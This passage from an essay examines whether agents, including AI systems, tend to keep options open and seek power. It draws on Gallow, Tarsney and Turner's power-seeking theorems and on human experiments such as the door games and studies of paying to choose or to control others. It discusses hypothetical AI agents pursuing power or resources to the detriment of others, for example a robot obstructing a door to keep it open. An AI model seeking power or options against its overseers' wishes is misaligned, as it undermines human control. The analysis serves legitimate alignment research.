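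In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants that an agent's goals are random and lets them concern both its acts and their outcomes. He proves that such an agent is equally likely to prefer either act in any single choice between two. But when one decision leads to another, he finds a bias towards keeping choices open. In his example, an agent is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are five prizes and the agent knows how much it wants each one, it takes the first only if that is its favourite, which happens one time in five. Gallow is a critic of instrumental convergence, but his reasoning and answer here are the same as those for the fork.

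Gallow then shows that this bias may have little to do with survival. Suppose the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With a limit of five rounds, it has six plans: take the safe option in one of the five rounds, or never take it. Five of the six plans start with Russian roulette, so if each plan were equally likely to suit the agent best, it would probably play in the first round.

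An agent would choose most of those plans only if it cared about the number of shots it had survived. If it cares about what it can do after the game, it gains nothing by playing and might die. Gallow's example is still a good warning against equating more choices with more safety, since an agent could risk its life for the chance of further choices.

### What an option costs

So far, the only disadvantage of going right at the fork has been an extra step. Suppose going right now also subtracts 0.5 from the agent's total reward. Assume again that the rewards at the end states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that the agent knows them and is patient enough to ignore the extra step.

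The agent goes right only if the best of B, C and D is worth more than A plus 0.5. This is impossible if A is above 0.5, because no reward exceeds 1. If A has some lower value a, the chance that the best of the three exceeds a + 0.5 is 1 − (a + 0.5)³. Adding this up over all values of a from 0 to 0.5 gives

0.5 − (1 − 0.5⁴)/4 = 0.266.

The fee therefore cuts the share of goals for which going right is better from 75% to about 27%. For any fee c between 0 and 1, the share is 3/4 − c + c⁴/4.

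| Fee for going right | Share favouring right, 3 end states | Share favouring right, 1,000 end states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 8% | 25% |

Adding options has a limited effect. With a fee of 0.5, the share of agents that go right stays below half, however many end states there are on the right, because half of all agents already have something worth more than 0.5 on the left. An agent that will learn its rewards only at the junction has a sharp threshold, accepting any fee below 1/4 and refusing any fee above it.

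However, many fees apply only once, while an agent can keep using an option for a long time. In the table, the fee applies to every step the agent spends at its destination. If a fee of 0.5 applies once and the agent then collects rewards for 100 steps, the fee averages 0.005 per step, and going right is still better for 74.5% of goals. If the agent collects rewards for only two steps, the fee averages 0.25 per step and the share falls to 50%.

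A short horizon therefore weakens the case for keeping options, even when the agent would give up no more to keep them. In an extreme example from Turner and colleagues, an agent that cares only about its next reward is equally likely to go either way. Even a very capable robot has little reason, on its last delivery before being scrapped, to give something up for an option it could use next year.

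Agents that are easy to satisfy also have less reason to pay a fee to go right. Suppose each end state has a 90% chance of satisfying the agent completely and otherwise doesn't satisfy it at all. Going right helps only if A fails and at least one of the other three succeeds, which happens about 10% of the time. The other 90% of agents would go left to avoid even a tiny fee. If each end state instead had a 1% chance of satisfying the agent and there were 1,000 of them on the right, about 99% of agents would have a reason to pay a small fee. Options are therefore worth most to an agent that wants something rare and can search many possibilities for it.

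Gallow finds similar drawbacks outside the fork. A larger menu takes longer to consider and may provoke resentment in others. He also imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and who would only delay the delivery by improving its technology first. More generally, something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his own ends, but he isn't going to try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail.

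Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that even "useful" needs more explanation, because Bostrom's argument depends on what it means to promote a goal. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and is not satisfied that either supports the dangerous form of instrumental convergence. One difficulty for a probability account is that the result depends on which alternative an action is compared with. Charging its battery makes a robot more likely to deliver the milk on time than doing nothing would, but perhaps less likely than setting off at once. Decision theory avoids this difficulty by comparing all the available actions, but then the drawbacks of each action matter again.

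An agent's other values can also stop it from pursuing more options, even if it would prefer to have them. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a related point about states, which may seek power but may not try to wipe out every competitor, because they care at least a little about the people living elsewhere.

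Gallow resists the idea that greater intelligence could reduce the downsides of keeping options open enough that nearly every agent would do it. He argues that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, and intelligence doesn't determine what it wants. He is right about downsides that come from an agent's values, such as a dislike of breaking in, which greater capability should do nothing to reduce. But other downsides are time or effort spent on the way to a goal, and a more capable agent may need less of both. For example, it should take less effort to work out how to keep an option open.

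The drawbacks of seeking power matter least when near-absolute power is within reach. Tarsney thinks an agent may accept large sacrifices and risks to get it, unless its prospects are already very good. He leaves open how likely an agent would be to try if it had only a small chance of success and failure would leave it much worse off. That depends on what goals we expect the agent to have, and the critics say the theorems leave those goals out.

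### When fewer options are better

In the cases so far, an agent gives up options only to save the resources needed to keep them. Sometimes an agent does better without an option even when keeping it takes no resources.

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain in bargaining by giving up the freedom to concede. Suppose a seller would accept any price above 100 and a buyer would pay up to 200. If the seller knows this, she may hold out for 180. If the buyer can first prove that he has locked away all but 120 of his money, she has to choose between 120 and no sale, so he gains from being unable to pay more. The commitment works only if she learns about it in time and believes it. If she has already committed herself to 180, there is no sale.

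Gallow gives an example in which an agent would give up paperclips, the only thing it wants, to avoid learning something. The agent first decides whether to hand over 90 paperclips, and later whether to hand over one. The day before, people who had analysed its program predicted the later choice, and gave it 100 paperclips if they expected it to hand over the one. Their predictions are never wrong. They tell the agent what they predicted unless it hands over the 90.

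Suppose the agent always picks the action it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen, as evidential decision theory recommends. Once it knows the prediction, it would lose a paperclip and gain nothing by handing one over, so it refuses. The predictors foresaw this, so it ends up with nothing. If it doesn't know the prediction, it would be pleased to learn it had handed one over, because that would mean the 100 are already there. The agent therefore gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, hands over one more later, and ends up with 9. It would have had 99 if it could have bound itself at the start to hand over the single paperclip whatever it learned.

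The earlier result that free information can't leave an agent worse off on average doesn't apply here. The landowner could ignore the news about his land, but the paperclip agent can't rely on its later self to ignore what it learns, and somebody else has already acted on a prediction of what that self will do.

People face a more familiar version of the problem when they have to resist temptation. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer analysed it in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), using choices among menus as Kreps had done. They gave each item two scores, u for how good the person thinks it is and v for how tempting it is. The value of a menu M is

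W(M) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over the items in the menu. The second term is the pull of the most tempting item, whether or not the person chooses it.

Suppose salad scores 4 for goodness and 0 for temptation, while cake scores 1 and 2. A kitchen with only salad is worth 4, and one with only cake is worth 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. With both, the dieter still eats the salad, because its total score of 4 is higher than the cake's 3, but the kitchen is worth only 4 − 2 = 2. Having to resist the cake loses her 2, so she would pay to have it removed, even though she knows she won't eat it. The tenant has the opposite attitude to the roof, which she also doesn't use.

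Defenders of instrumental convergence can answer that being able to commit is a valuable option. The buyer gains only because he can choose to lock his money away. Before he does, he has more possible futures than a buyer who cannot, including one in which he buys at 120. On a measure like Tarsney's, which is based on the outcomes an agent can bring about, giving up an action can increase the agent's power.

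That answer preserves the claim that power is a useful means, but it makes power a worse guide to behaviour, because an observer who expected the buyer to keep every course of action open would be wrong. These exceptions arise only when another agent responds to the commitment or a later self would choose differently. A machine with a single stable goal wouldn't need to protect itself from later temptation, and a robot alone in a warehouse has nobody to bargain with.

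### Where both sides would expect option-keeping

Gallow and Tarsney disagree about how much instrumental convergence can predict, but their results overlap. Each implies that an agent with unknown goals will favour keeping choices for later, other things being equal. The critics' objections mostly concern how often other things are equal. Someone on either side could expect an agent to keep an option if all of the following held:

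- The agent's goal concerns results in the world, and the option may help to bring them about.
- The agent knows about the option, can use it, and would find it hard to get back.
- It has enough time ahead of it to repay what it spends on keeping the option.
- Keeping the option doesn't conflict much with anything else it values, including values it acquired in training.
- Neither another agent nor its own later self would turn its freedom to choose against it.

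A more capable agent is more likely to meet the second condition, because it will notice more options and find more uses for them. Capability may also shorten the time the agent needs under the third condition. But capability doesn't by itself give an agent a lasting goal, remove its scruples or change how others respond to it.

A warehouse robot that had years of unpredictable deliveries ahead and could keep a spare door unlocked by leaving a box in the way would meet all five conditions. It would no longer meet them all if its work ended that evening, if it had learned never to obstruct a door, or if thieves were waiting outside.

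## Do people keep options for later use or for their own sake?

A person who keeps an option only because it may be useful later should let it go once it can no longer be useful. She should also stop protecting it if she could get it back at any time without giving anything up. A person with a drive to hold on to options may go on protecting them in both cases and end up worse off. A third kind of person simply wants to have many options, like an agent that maximises empowerment. She would keep an option that can't be useful, but wouldn't mind it closing if she could reopen it freely, because she could still do everything she could do before.

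| Why the person keeps options | An option that can no longer pay | An option that she could reopen for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| She expects to use them | Lets it go | Lets it close |
| She likes having many | Keeps it, up to a price | Lets it close |
| She has a drive against losing them | Keeps it, up to a price | Keeps it open anyway |

In everyday life we can rarely tell whether someone keeps an option for later use or for its own sake, because nobody knows whether they will need it one day. In an experiment, researchers can set the value of each option and see whether people give up more than that to keep it.

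### The door games

Shin and Ariely studied this with a computer game in *Keeping Doors Open* (2004). The player sees three doors, and clicking on one takes her into a room. Each further click in that room pays her a few cents, drawn at random. She has a fixed number of clicks, and switching rooms uses one up, so each switch costs her one payment.

For some players, all three doors stayed available. For others, every click shrank the two unused doors by a fifteenth of their original width. One click on a shrinking door restored it to full size, but a door that the player ignored for 15 clicks disappeared permanently.

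In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each. Every room paid an average of 3 cents a click, though payments varied more in some rooms than in others, and the players didn't know any of this at the start. Players with permanent doors switched rooms an average of 7.47 times, compared with 16.70 times for players with vanishing doors. A player who moves on after every seven clicks needs about 15 switches to keep all three doors open to the end, so the average player with vanishing doors switched often enough to keep them all open.

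The most profitable plan was to pick any room and stay there. Players with permanent doors earned 8% less than this plan would have earned, and players with vanishing doors earned 14% less. Shin and Ariely don't count this loss as proof of a mistake, because players could discover that the rooms were equally good only by looking around. A player who cares only about earnings also has a reason to visit an unfamiliar door before it vanishes. But what she learns is worth less as her clicks run out, and even in the last ten clicks, players with vanishing doors switched more often than the others, 1.27 times against 0.75.

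The second experiment tested whether people switched in order to learn. The 105 players had 50 clicks each. Some got no information, some had 50 unpaid practice clicks first, and some heard in advance that all three rooms paid the same on average and saw a graph of the payments. Players with either kind of information switched less overall. The threat of losing doors still made people switch more, and this effect didn't differ significantly between the three levels of information. The experiment shows that information doesn't remove the effect, but each of the six groups had fewer than 20 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in the effect's size.

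Shin and Ariely also counted "pecking", in which a player leaves a room, clicks once in another and comes straight back. This takes three clicks to see one payment, so the player learns almost nothing. Players rarely wasted clicks this way, averaging 0.36 pecks each when doors could vanish and 0.07 when doors were permanent. The room that each player gave up on first is more informative. Players with permanent doors stopped visiting that room after about 10 clicks, which suggests that they had seen enough of it by then, while players with vanishing doors kept going back to theirs until about click 27.

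Perhaps people didn't notice what switching lost them. In the third experiment, 86 players first had 100 practice clicks, and some then paid a visible fee of 3 cents for each switch, on top of the lost click. Players who paid the fee switched less than those who didn't (6.65 times against 10.8), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. As before, the threat of losing doors had a clear effect, raising the average from 5.36 switches to 13.26. Shin and Ariely describe the fee as doubling the price of a switch, but their list of payoffs gives an average of 10 cents a click, so the fee seems to have added only about 30%. The players may therefore have been more sensitive to price than the experiment suggests.

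### Doors that reopen for nothing

The fourth experiment separates a dislike of losing options from a wish to have them. It had 91 players in five groups, and this time the rooms differed slightly, paying an average of 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents a click. As before, one group had permanent doors and another had vanishing doors. In the other three groups, players could bring back a vanished door by clicking a box above where it had been, at a price of 0, 6 or 30 cents depending on the group. That click also took them straight into the room, as clicking the door would have.

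A player who could reopen doors for free could therefore do exactly what a player with permanent doors could do, in the same number of clicks. She was like the tenant whose landlord would unlock the roof whenever she asked.

| What happened to neglected doors | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| They stayed | 6.06 |
| They vanished for good | 12.76 |
| They vanished, but reopened for nothing | 10.38 |
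| They vanished, but reopened for 6 cents | 13.00 |
| They vanished, but reopened for 30 cents | 12.12 |

Players who could reopen doors for free switched between doors significantly more than players whose doors never closed, and not significantly less than players whose doors closed for good. The price of reopening made no significant difference. Free reopening preserves flexibility completely, so someone who cared only about flexibility should have let the doors close. Shin and Ariely conclude that players switched mainly because they were averse to losing doors, and less because they wanted flexibility.

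This result also counts against the idea that people behave as if they were maximising empowerment, because the players' empowerment didn't depend on whether a door was visible. It fits better with reactance, which also concerns freedoms people believe they already have, although nobody in this game was trying to control the players.

The groups were small, however, with about 18 people in each. Of the four groups with vanishing doors, the one with free reopening switched least, so a wish for flexibility may have had an effect that the experiment was too small to detect. Some players may not have trusted the reopening rule until they had tried it. The stakes were also tiny. Players with free reopening made about four more switches than those with permanent doors, which lost them around 13 cents each. People might well resist the urge to switch if they stood to lose much more, such as a week's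 pay.

### Options that differ and options that change

A test with three equally good rooms is odd, because a player who keeps looking for the best one will never find it. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, tested 32 people on a version with nine doors and 300 clicks. For half the players, every room gave an average of 3 points a click. For the other half, three rooms gave 1 point, three gave 3 and three gave 5.

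When the rooms differed, players generally ended with one to three options, mostly good ones, even if neglected doors could vanish. They kept four to six when the rooms were equal. Players with equal rooms and vanishing doors still switched about four times in their last ten clicks, too late for anything they learned to be much use. So people can let options go if they can see that the options are worse, and some of the overpayment in the original games probably came from the rooms being so hard to tell apart.

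Ejova and colleagues' groups had only eight people each, and they behaved very differently from one another. Even among players with equal rooms and permanent doors, six settled down quickly while two explored for the entire game. If there is a drive here, its strength varies a lot between people, or some are much better at overruling it.

People often keep an option because the one they rely on may get worse. The original games left out this reason too. In *Foraging for Alternatives*, Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) asked 63 students at the University of Göttingen to play in three imaginary casinos, each with three rooms and a slot machine in every room. The students heard rumours that the machines in one casino paid more the longer a visitor stayed in a room, that those in another paid less, and that those in the third stayed the same. None of the machines actually changed in this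 way, so the casinos differed only in what the students expected.

In the casino with supposedly steady machines, the threat of losing rooms raised the average number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9. The threat had a much larger effect in the casino where students expected the machines to run down. A player who expects her machine to run down will soon need another, so she should respond more strongly to the threat if she is planning ahead. A drive to keep rooms available regardless of future need wouldn't explain the difference.

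Yet the effect persisted in the casino where the machines supposedly improved with use, and where a player should have picked one room and stayed. Neth and colleagues suggest that the students may not have fully believed the rumour. They also argue that good options are rarely guaranteed to stay good, so a general habit of keeping some alternatives may be sensible.

The habit of keeping options open can look like an error to a researcher who tests it only where the options aren't needed. Suppose a grocer buys from one supplier but keeps an account with a second by placing small orders that lose her 5 a year. The account saves her 50 if the first supplier fails, so it is worth keeping when the chance of failure is above 10% a year. Now suppose that a quarter of suppliers have a 60% chance of failing each year, the rest never fail, and she can't tell which kind she has. The overall chance of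 failure is 15%, so keeping the account gains her 2.5 a year on average. But a researcher who watched only grocers whose suppliers never fail would see every one of them lose 5 a year for no benefit.

Good rooms in the door games stayed good, like reliable suppliers. Players who kept other doors open because they had learned elsewhere that good options go bad would have looked irrational there, even if the habit served them well in the rest of their lives. But this explanation works less well for players who knew that all the rooms paid the same, or who could reopen a door for free. Anyone who still protects an option under those conditions isn't calculating its later use, even if they formed the habit for good reasons.

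If people keep options because the world changes, they should keep more of them when it changes faster. Navarro, Tran and Baz (2018), in *Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task*, tested this by varying how quickly payoffs changed. They recruited 400 people online for one experiment and 300 for another. Each person played three games of 50 clicks with six options. Some players had permanent options, while others lost any option they ignored for 15 clicks. Within each group, the average payoffs stayed fixed for some players and drifted slowly or quickly for others.

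In the first experiment, players whose options could vanish had an average of 4.6 open over a game when payoffs were fixed, 4.9 when payoffs drifted slowly and 5.2 when they drifted quickly. A player who picked one option at the start and never left it would have averaged about 2.5. People therefore kept more options open when payoffs changed faster, as they should, but the difference was small, and they kept many open even when payoffs were fixed. In the second experiment, payoffs had no upper limit, so one option often pulled far ahead of the rest, and faster drift no longer led people to keep more options open. This is also reasonable, because people have less need for alternatives when one option is far better.

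Players chose worse when options could vanish. With fixed payoffs in the first experiment, players with permanent options picked one of the two best options 96% of the time by the end of a game. Players with vanishing options did so 82% of the time, either because they were picking weaker options to keep them available or because they had already lost a good one. Navarro and colleagues also compared people with a learning model that closely predicted their choices when options were permanent. When options could vanish, people chose worse than the model. The gap was widest in the earlier games, so practice seems to correct part of the error.

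### Paying to make one's own choice

Players in the door games had to visit a room to keep it available, so we can't fully separate the wish to have an option from the wish to use it. Other experiments test whether people value choosing even when it can't help them later.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, analysed the decisions of 50 people picking the better of two shapes. A correct pick earned £10 in one part of the experiment and avoided a loss of £10 in the other. No rule connected the shapes with the outcomes, so everyone was right about half the time. For each decision, participants then saw how often a different computer adviser was right and what it charged for a correct pick, and could let it decide for them.

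The advisers were the better choice in half the trials, but people used them only 29% of the time. People kept the decision in nearly half of the cases where an adviser would have done better, but handed it over in only about 5% of the cases where an adviser would have done worse. In the part where they could win money, their own choices were worth £5 on average, yet an adviser had to be worth £8.15 before they were as likely to use it as to choose for themselves.

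Some of that gap came from overconfidence, because people thought they picked correctly 57% of the time. After allowing for this, they were still willing to give up £2.50 to make a choice that could win them money, and £3.53 to make one that could lose them money. These figures are the amounts at which people were undecided. Their actual losses were smaller, averaging around 70p a trial.

No pair of shapes came up twice, and people didn't see how their choices turned out, so keeping a decision taught them nothing and left nothing open for later. Option value therefore can't explain why they kept decisions, though a dislike of relying on an adviser might. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues believe that people knew they were losing money, because on average they judged accurately how well they were delegating. But individual estimates were only loosely related to how well each person delegated,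 so some participants were probably more aware of the loss than others.

*Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, 2023) removed the adviser's fee and most of the uncertainty. In the first experiment, 58 people repeatedly decided whether to choose between two pictures themselves or take one a computer picked. They had already learned how often each picture led to a reward. The better of the two pictures they could choose between led to a reward exactly as often as the computer's, and people opted to choose for themselves 64% of the time.

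In one version, the computer's picture always gave a reward, while one of the free pictures always did and the other never did. Choosing couldn't increase people's reward and left room for mistakes. They still chose for themselves 66% of the time, and were rewarded on 98.9% of those trials, against 100% when they left it to the computer. They behaved a little like an agent at the fork that knows it wants B but still wants a door to C, which it knows is worthless. But the reward was only a euro symbol on a screen. Participants received a fixed payment and a bonus for doing the task properly, so an extra mistake didn't directly lose them money.

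Perhaps people value choice because it gives them control. To test this, Munuera and colleagues had the computer sometimes swap the picture a person had selected for the other one. With no swaps, the preference for choosing was 69%. It was 2.4 percentage points lower when 15% of selections were swapped and 5.4 points lower when 30% were, differences small enough to be due to chance. However, the swaps clearly made people who had just taken the computer's option less likely to go back to choosing. The evidence that control matters is therefore mixed. Variety seems a less likely motive, because the computer picked at random between two pictures of its own, and people still preferred to choose.

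Rats, pigeons and monkeys share this preference, according to earlier studies that Munuera and colleagues cite. The animals worked for food or drink, so the rewards mattered to them more than a symbol on a screen. Since the preference appears in such different species, it probably doesn't depend on language or on a culture that prizes freedom.

But a preference for choice can also come from a bias in learning. Suppose an animal is learning about three levers that each give a reward half the time. After limited experience, it is equally likely to estimate each lever's chance of reward as 0.4 or 0.6. When it is offered one lever, its estimate averages 0.5. When it can choose between two, it uses the higher estimate, which is 0.6 three times out of four and averages 0.55. The animal would therefore prefer the pair, even though the second lever gains it nothing and even if it has no liking for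 choice. This bias shrinks as the animal learns more. It can't explain what people did when one free picture always gave a reward and the other never did, because they had nothing left to misjudge. Munuera and colleagues say that earlier studies couldn't settle which explanation was right, so the animal findings are weaker evidence for a drive than they first seem.

### Looking for options that lead to more options

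The door games can show how people respond to losing options, but not whether they seek options they have never had. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) studied this in the records of 29,493 people playing Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements two at a time to make new ones, such as lava from fire and earth. The game has 720 elements, and any element a player makes stays available for good.

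Brändle and colleagues scored each element by how many others it could help to make, a simple version of empowerment. "Human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. Players were more likely to use a new element straight away if it had a high score, although the game didn't show them the scores. They were also more likely to carry on playing after making high-scoring elements. They were less likely to carry on if they had simply made something new recently, perhaps because people like to stop on a success. Players also seemed to favour elements they had rarely tried, so empowerment was only part of what guided them.

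The effect of empowerment disappeared in a version without recognisable objects. People can guess that a human will be more useful than an alien, but they can't make such guesses when the names are meaningless. So people look for options that open up further options, and they use general knowledge to find them, whereas the agents that Salge and colleagues built had an exact model of their world.

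We still can't tell whether the players valued options for their own sake, because the goal of the game is to make new elements and productive elements help players do that. We also can't tell how hard players would have tried to keep an element, because they couldn't lose any.

### When people give choice up

People will give up only so much reward to choose for themselves. In a second experiment, Munuera and colleagues made the computer's picture give a reward more often, while the better free-choice picture still gave one 75% of the time.

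| How often the computer's picture paid | How often people chose for themselves |
|---|---|
| 75% | 68% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 95% | 39% |

They estimate that people would be undecided, on average, when the computer's option was worth about 17% more. Yet at the highest rate, 32 of the 36 participants still sometimes chose for themselves. An agent would behave this way if it gave open options a modest value of their own and weighed that value against its other goals.

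People also give up choice more readily when they are bad at choosing. In *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2022) had 77 students draw cards worth between $1 and $9, and told them that most people averaged $5. An automated "Choice Manager" let them pick their own cards in half the rounds, and a "No-Choice Manager" picked for them in the other half. In the easy version of the game, players had to find the best of four decks. In the hard version, they had to discover a complicated sequence, which most of them could not do, while the No-Choice Manager did moderately well.

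For the easy game, 85% preferred the manager who let them choose, but for the hard game, 56% preferred the one who didn't. People who felt less capable were more willing to give up control, and how financially secure they felt explained part of this effect. DeCaro and colleagues suggest that losses draw attention to money and away from the pleasure of choosing. The students were more satisfied with a gain when they had chosen the card themselves, but no happier about a loss.

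Much of this is sensible, since anyone who loses money by choosing has a reason to let a better player take over. It's harder to explain why 44% still wanted to choose in the hard game, although a few of them may have been good at it. In an earlier experiment by the same group, in 2020, people were offered jobs with the two managers, and the job that allowed choice always paid less. When the difference was only a dollar, 64% took the job with choice, but up to 93% turned it down when the difference was much larger, such as $1 against $9.

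The prospect of losing money doesn't seem to be enough to make people hand over control. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' participants paid at least as much to choose for themselves when they could only lose money. But they didn't see the results of the decisions they kept, while DeCaro and colleagues' students had watched themselves fail at the hard game and seen the manager do better.

### An inherited drive or a learned one

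Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues speculate about why people came to value choice, and offer three possible reasons. One is that what people choose for themselves usually suits them better than what others choose for them, so choosing comes to feel rewarding. A second is that getting extra reward from their own successes helps people learn, because they can repeat an action that worked. The third is that people dislike ambiguity, and may find it less clear what will happen if someone else decides.

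The first explanation doesn't require a special evolved drive. A child who is usually happier with the sandwich she picked than with the one her father picked could learn to enjoy picking, much as a dog learns to enjoy the sound of a tin opener. By adulthood she might want to choose even when it doesn't benefit her. Someone who has often lost things that were hard to replace could learn to protect her options in the same way. Nearly all the participants in these experiments were adults, so they had had years in which they could have learned these preferences.

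Evolution could also have produced the same behaviour. Munuera and colleagues suggest that choice may have become rewarding because it helped animals gain control and find more rewards in the environments where their learning systems evolved. But none of these experiments compares that explanation with learning during an animal's lifetime. A better test would be to raise animals so that having a choice never led to a better outcome, then see whether they still preferred to have one. Researchers could also compare related species. If the drive evolved to keep options open, it should be stronger in a species whose food sources come and go than in one whose food is always in the same place.

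Even an inherited resistance to losing options might have evolved for some purpose other than keeping options open. Shin and Ariely's players behaved as if losing a door were unpleasant in itself, and people dislike losing many things, including mugs, money and lottery tickets. If a general aversion to loss evolved because it helped animals hold on to food or territory, people might feel it about a door on a screen, or a roof they never visit, just because they think of it as theirs.

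## From keeping one's own freedom to holding power over others

The tenant who lost access to her roof could ask the landlord to unlock the door, which would only restore an option she used to have. She could also ask for a key to the cellar, which would give her an option she never had. Buying the building would go further, because she could then decide who goes up to the roof and take options away from the other tenants.

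Power over others is the ability to determine what other agents can do. A person can be free of other people's control without having any power over them. So even if people inherit a drive to keep their options, or an AI system keeps its options as a means to its goal, it doesn't follow that either will try to dominate anyone. The theories differ in how fully they explain how keeping one's own options could lead to seeking power over others.

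| Theory | Avoiding the loss of options | Gaining new options | Reducing other agents' options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactance | Yes, for freedoms a person believes she has | No | Only as a way to restore her own freedom |
| Option value | Yes | Yes, if they are worth the price | Not covered |
| Power-seeking theorems | Yes | Yes | Conjectured, but not proved |
| Empowerment | Yes | Yes | Only if it increases the agent's own empowerment |

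Defending one's own freedom can still limit someone else's. A tenant who wins back her access to the roof takes away the landlord's option to close it. But if she feels only reactance, she will stop once she has her old access back. The other three theories do not distinguish between options an agent already has and options it could get.

These theories also treat other agents as part of the environment. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they write that they do not formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower others.

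### Why people want power

A powerful job can give someone influence over other people, autonomy (freedom from their influence), or both. In *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?*, Lammers, Stoker and colleagues (2016) investigated whether people who desire power want influence or autonomy. They ran nine correlational and experimental studies in Europe, the United States and India. Experiencing power as autonomy predicted how much people desired it, but experiencing it as influence did not. Gaining autonomy also satisfied people's desire for power, but gaining influence did not.

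If people want power for the autonomy it gives them, they should stop wanting more once they have that autonomy. A self-employed carpenter who chooses her own jobs and hours should have little wish to manage anyone. A supervisor who only reads out someone else's orders has influence but no autonomy, so he should still want promotion.

Dubois, Inesi and colleagues (2011), in *Power and Choice*, had already proposed a slightly different stopping point. They argued that power over others and choice for oneself both serve a need for personal control, so a person who lacks one will want more of the other. They also predicted that once people had either, adding the other would bring diminishing returns. Six experiments supported these predictions.

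The Association for Psychological Science's *We've Got to Have It Under Control* describes two of the six experiments. In one, volunteers who thought about being powerless preferred a shop with 15 options to a shop with three. They were also willing to drive farther or wait longer to reach it than volunteers led to think about having power. In the other, volunteers deprived of choice expressed a stronger wish for a high-power position than volunteers who had a choice. In the association's *It's All About Control*, Inesi suggests that an organisation could make a low-level job feel better by letting the employee choose how to do the work or which project to take on.

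The two accounts agree about the carpenter but not about the supervisor. If any kind of power supplies personal control, giving orders should reduce the supervisor's wish for choice, even when the orders come from someone else. Lammers and colleagues' results suggest that it wouldn't. The researchers could explain the earlier experiments by saying that people who imagine having power usually imagine the autonomy that comes with it.

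In a 2009 experiment with 113 people, Lammers and two colleagues found that influence and autonomy had opposite effects on stereotyping but similar effects on how readily people took action. *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”* repeated the experiment with 295 people and reproduced only part of the result on stereotyping and none of the result on taking action. Neither experiment measured the desire for power, so the failure doesn't directly undermine the 2016 findings, but it is a reason to seek independent replications of them too.

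A survey fits the idea that the desire for power has a stopping point. Univers' *Power is not addictive* reports that Lammers and his collaborators sent a questionnaire to highly educated readers of the Dutch magazine Intermediair and got about a thousand responses. People in senior positions were less hungry for power than the researchers had expected from the popular view that power is addictive. This is mildly surprising, since you might expect ambitious people to win more of the senior posts. One possible explanation is that holding power satisfies some of the desire for it, but a survey taken at one time can't show whether anyone's desire shrank.

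### Paying to decide for someone else

People may say they want autonomy rather than power because it sounds more respectable. Economists have therefore tested whether people will pay for influence over others when it brings them no autonomy.

Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, recruited 1,800 people online in the United States, Mexico, the United Kingdom, Germany, Poland and Portugal. Each main participant first made ten choices about two strangers. In each choice, she could give both strangers 2,000 points, or give one 3,000 and the other an amount that a program adjusted between rounds until it found an unequal split she considered as good as the equal one. She received 2,000 points herself whatever she chose.

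She then saw the same two splits again, with two new strangers, and could either choose between them herself or leave the choice to a delegate. Because she liked the splits equally, choosing could not get the strangers a split she preferred. Nobody was watching, so she could not gain status by choosing either. The researchers varied the price of choosing to measure how much she valued making the choice herself.

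The first stage found a point of indifference for 1,514 people. Of these, 41.4% were willing to pay to make the choice, 39.8% would pay nothing either way, and 18.8% would pay to avoid making it. Those who wanted to choose gave up 8.2% of their endowment on average, but the average over everyone was only 2.5%.

These people may have wanted to influence strangers, or may just have liked choosing. Munuera and colleagues' subjects liked to choose even when it affected nobody else and couldn't increase their own reward. Gomez-Martinez and Herz excluded control over one's own payoff, but that doesn't rule out a liking for making decisions. Another of their results counts against this explanation. People who paid more to decide also held more favourable views of rule by a strong leader or the army, and scored higher on social dominance orientation, which measures how far someone approves of some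 groups dominating others. It isn't obvious why a mere liking for choosing would go with those attitudes.

A laboratory experiment in *The Allures of Power* (Gidseg, 2025) comes closer to separating the two motives. It builds on a game by Pikulina and Tergiman (2017), who let people pay a fixed fee to set another player's earnings anywhere between $0 and $16.30. In Gidseg's version, both players start with $12.30, and one of them can spend up to $2 on power over the other's earnings. The more she spends, the more she can change them. For example, in a round where each dollar buys the power to raise the other player's earnings by up to $3, someone who spends $1 can give the other player any amount from $0 to $3. If she then gives $1.50, she has bought twice as much power as she used.

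Subjects often bought more power than they used. They learned nothing between buying the power and using it, so option value can't explain why they bought the extra. When Gidseg later offered some of them a plain choice between two outcomes, they preferred the one they could have had without buying any power over the one they had paid for.

Each subject also played a version in which the power affected only her partner's points, which were worth nothing. Many bought as much power there as when real money was at stake. Gidseg takes this as evidence that people value discretion, the range of outcomes they can choose from, for its own sake. The result also makes domination a less likely motive for most of these subjects, because points that nobody can spend give little control over anyone. However, Pikulina and Tergiman had concluded that the preference for power is tied to relationships between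 individuals, so the question isn't settled.

| Type of subject | How the subject used power | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Capricious | Raised a partner's earnings at least once and lowered them at least once | 37% |
| Benevolent | Never lowered a partner's earnings | 28% |
| Selfish | Bought power no more than once | 24% |
| Malevolent | Never raised a partner's earnings | 10% |

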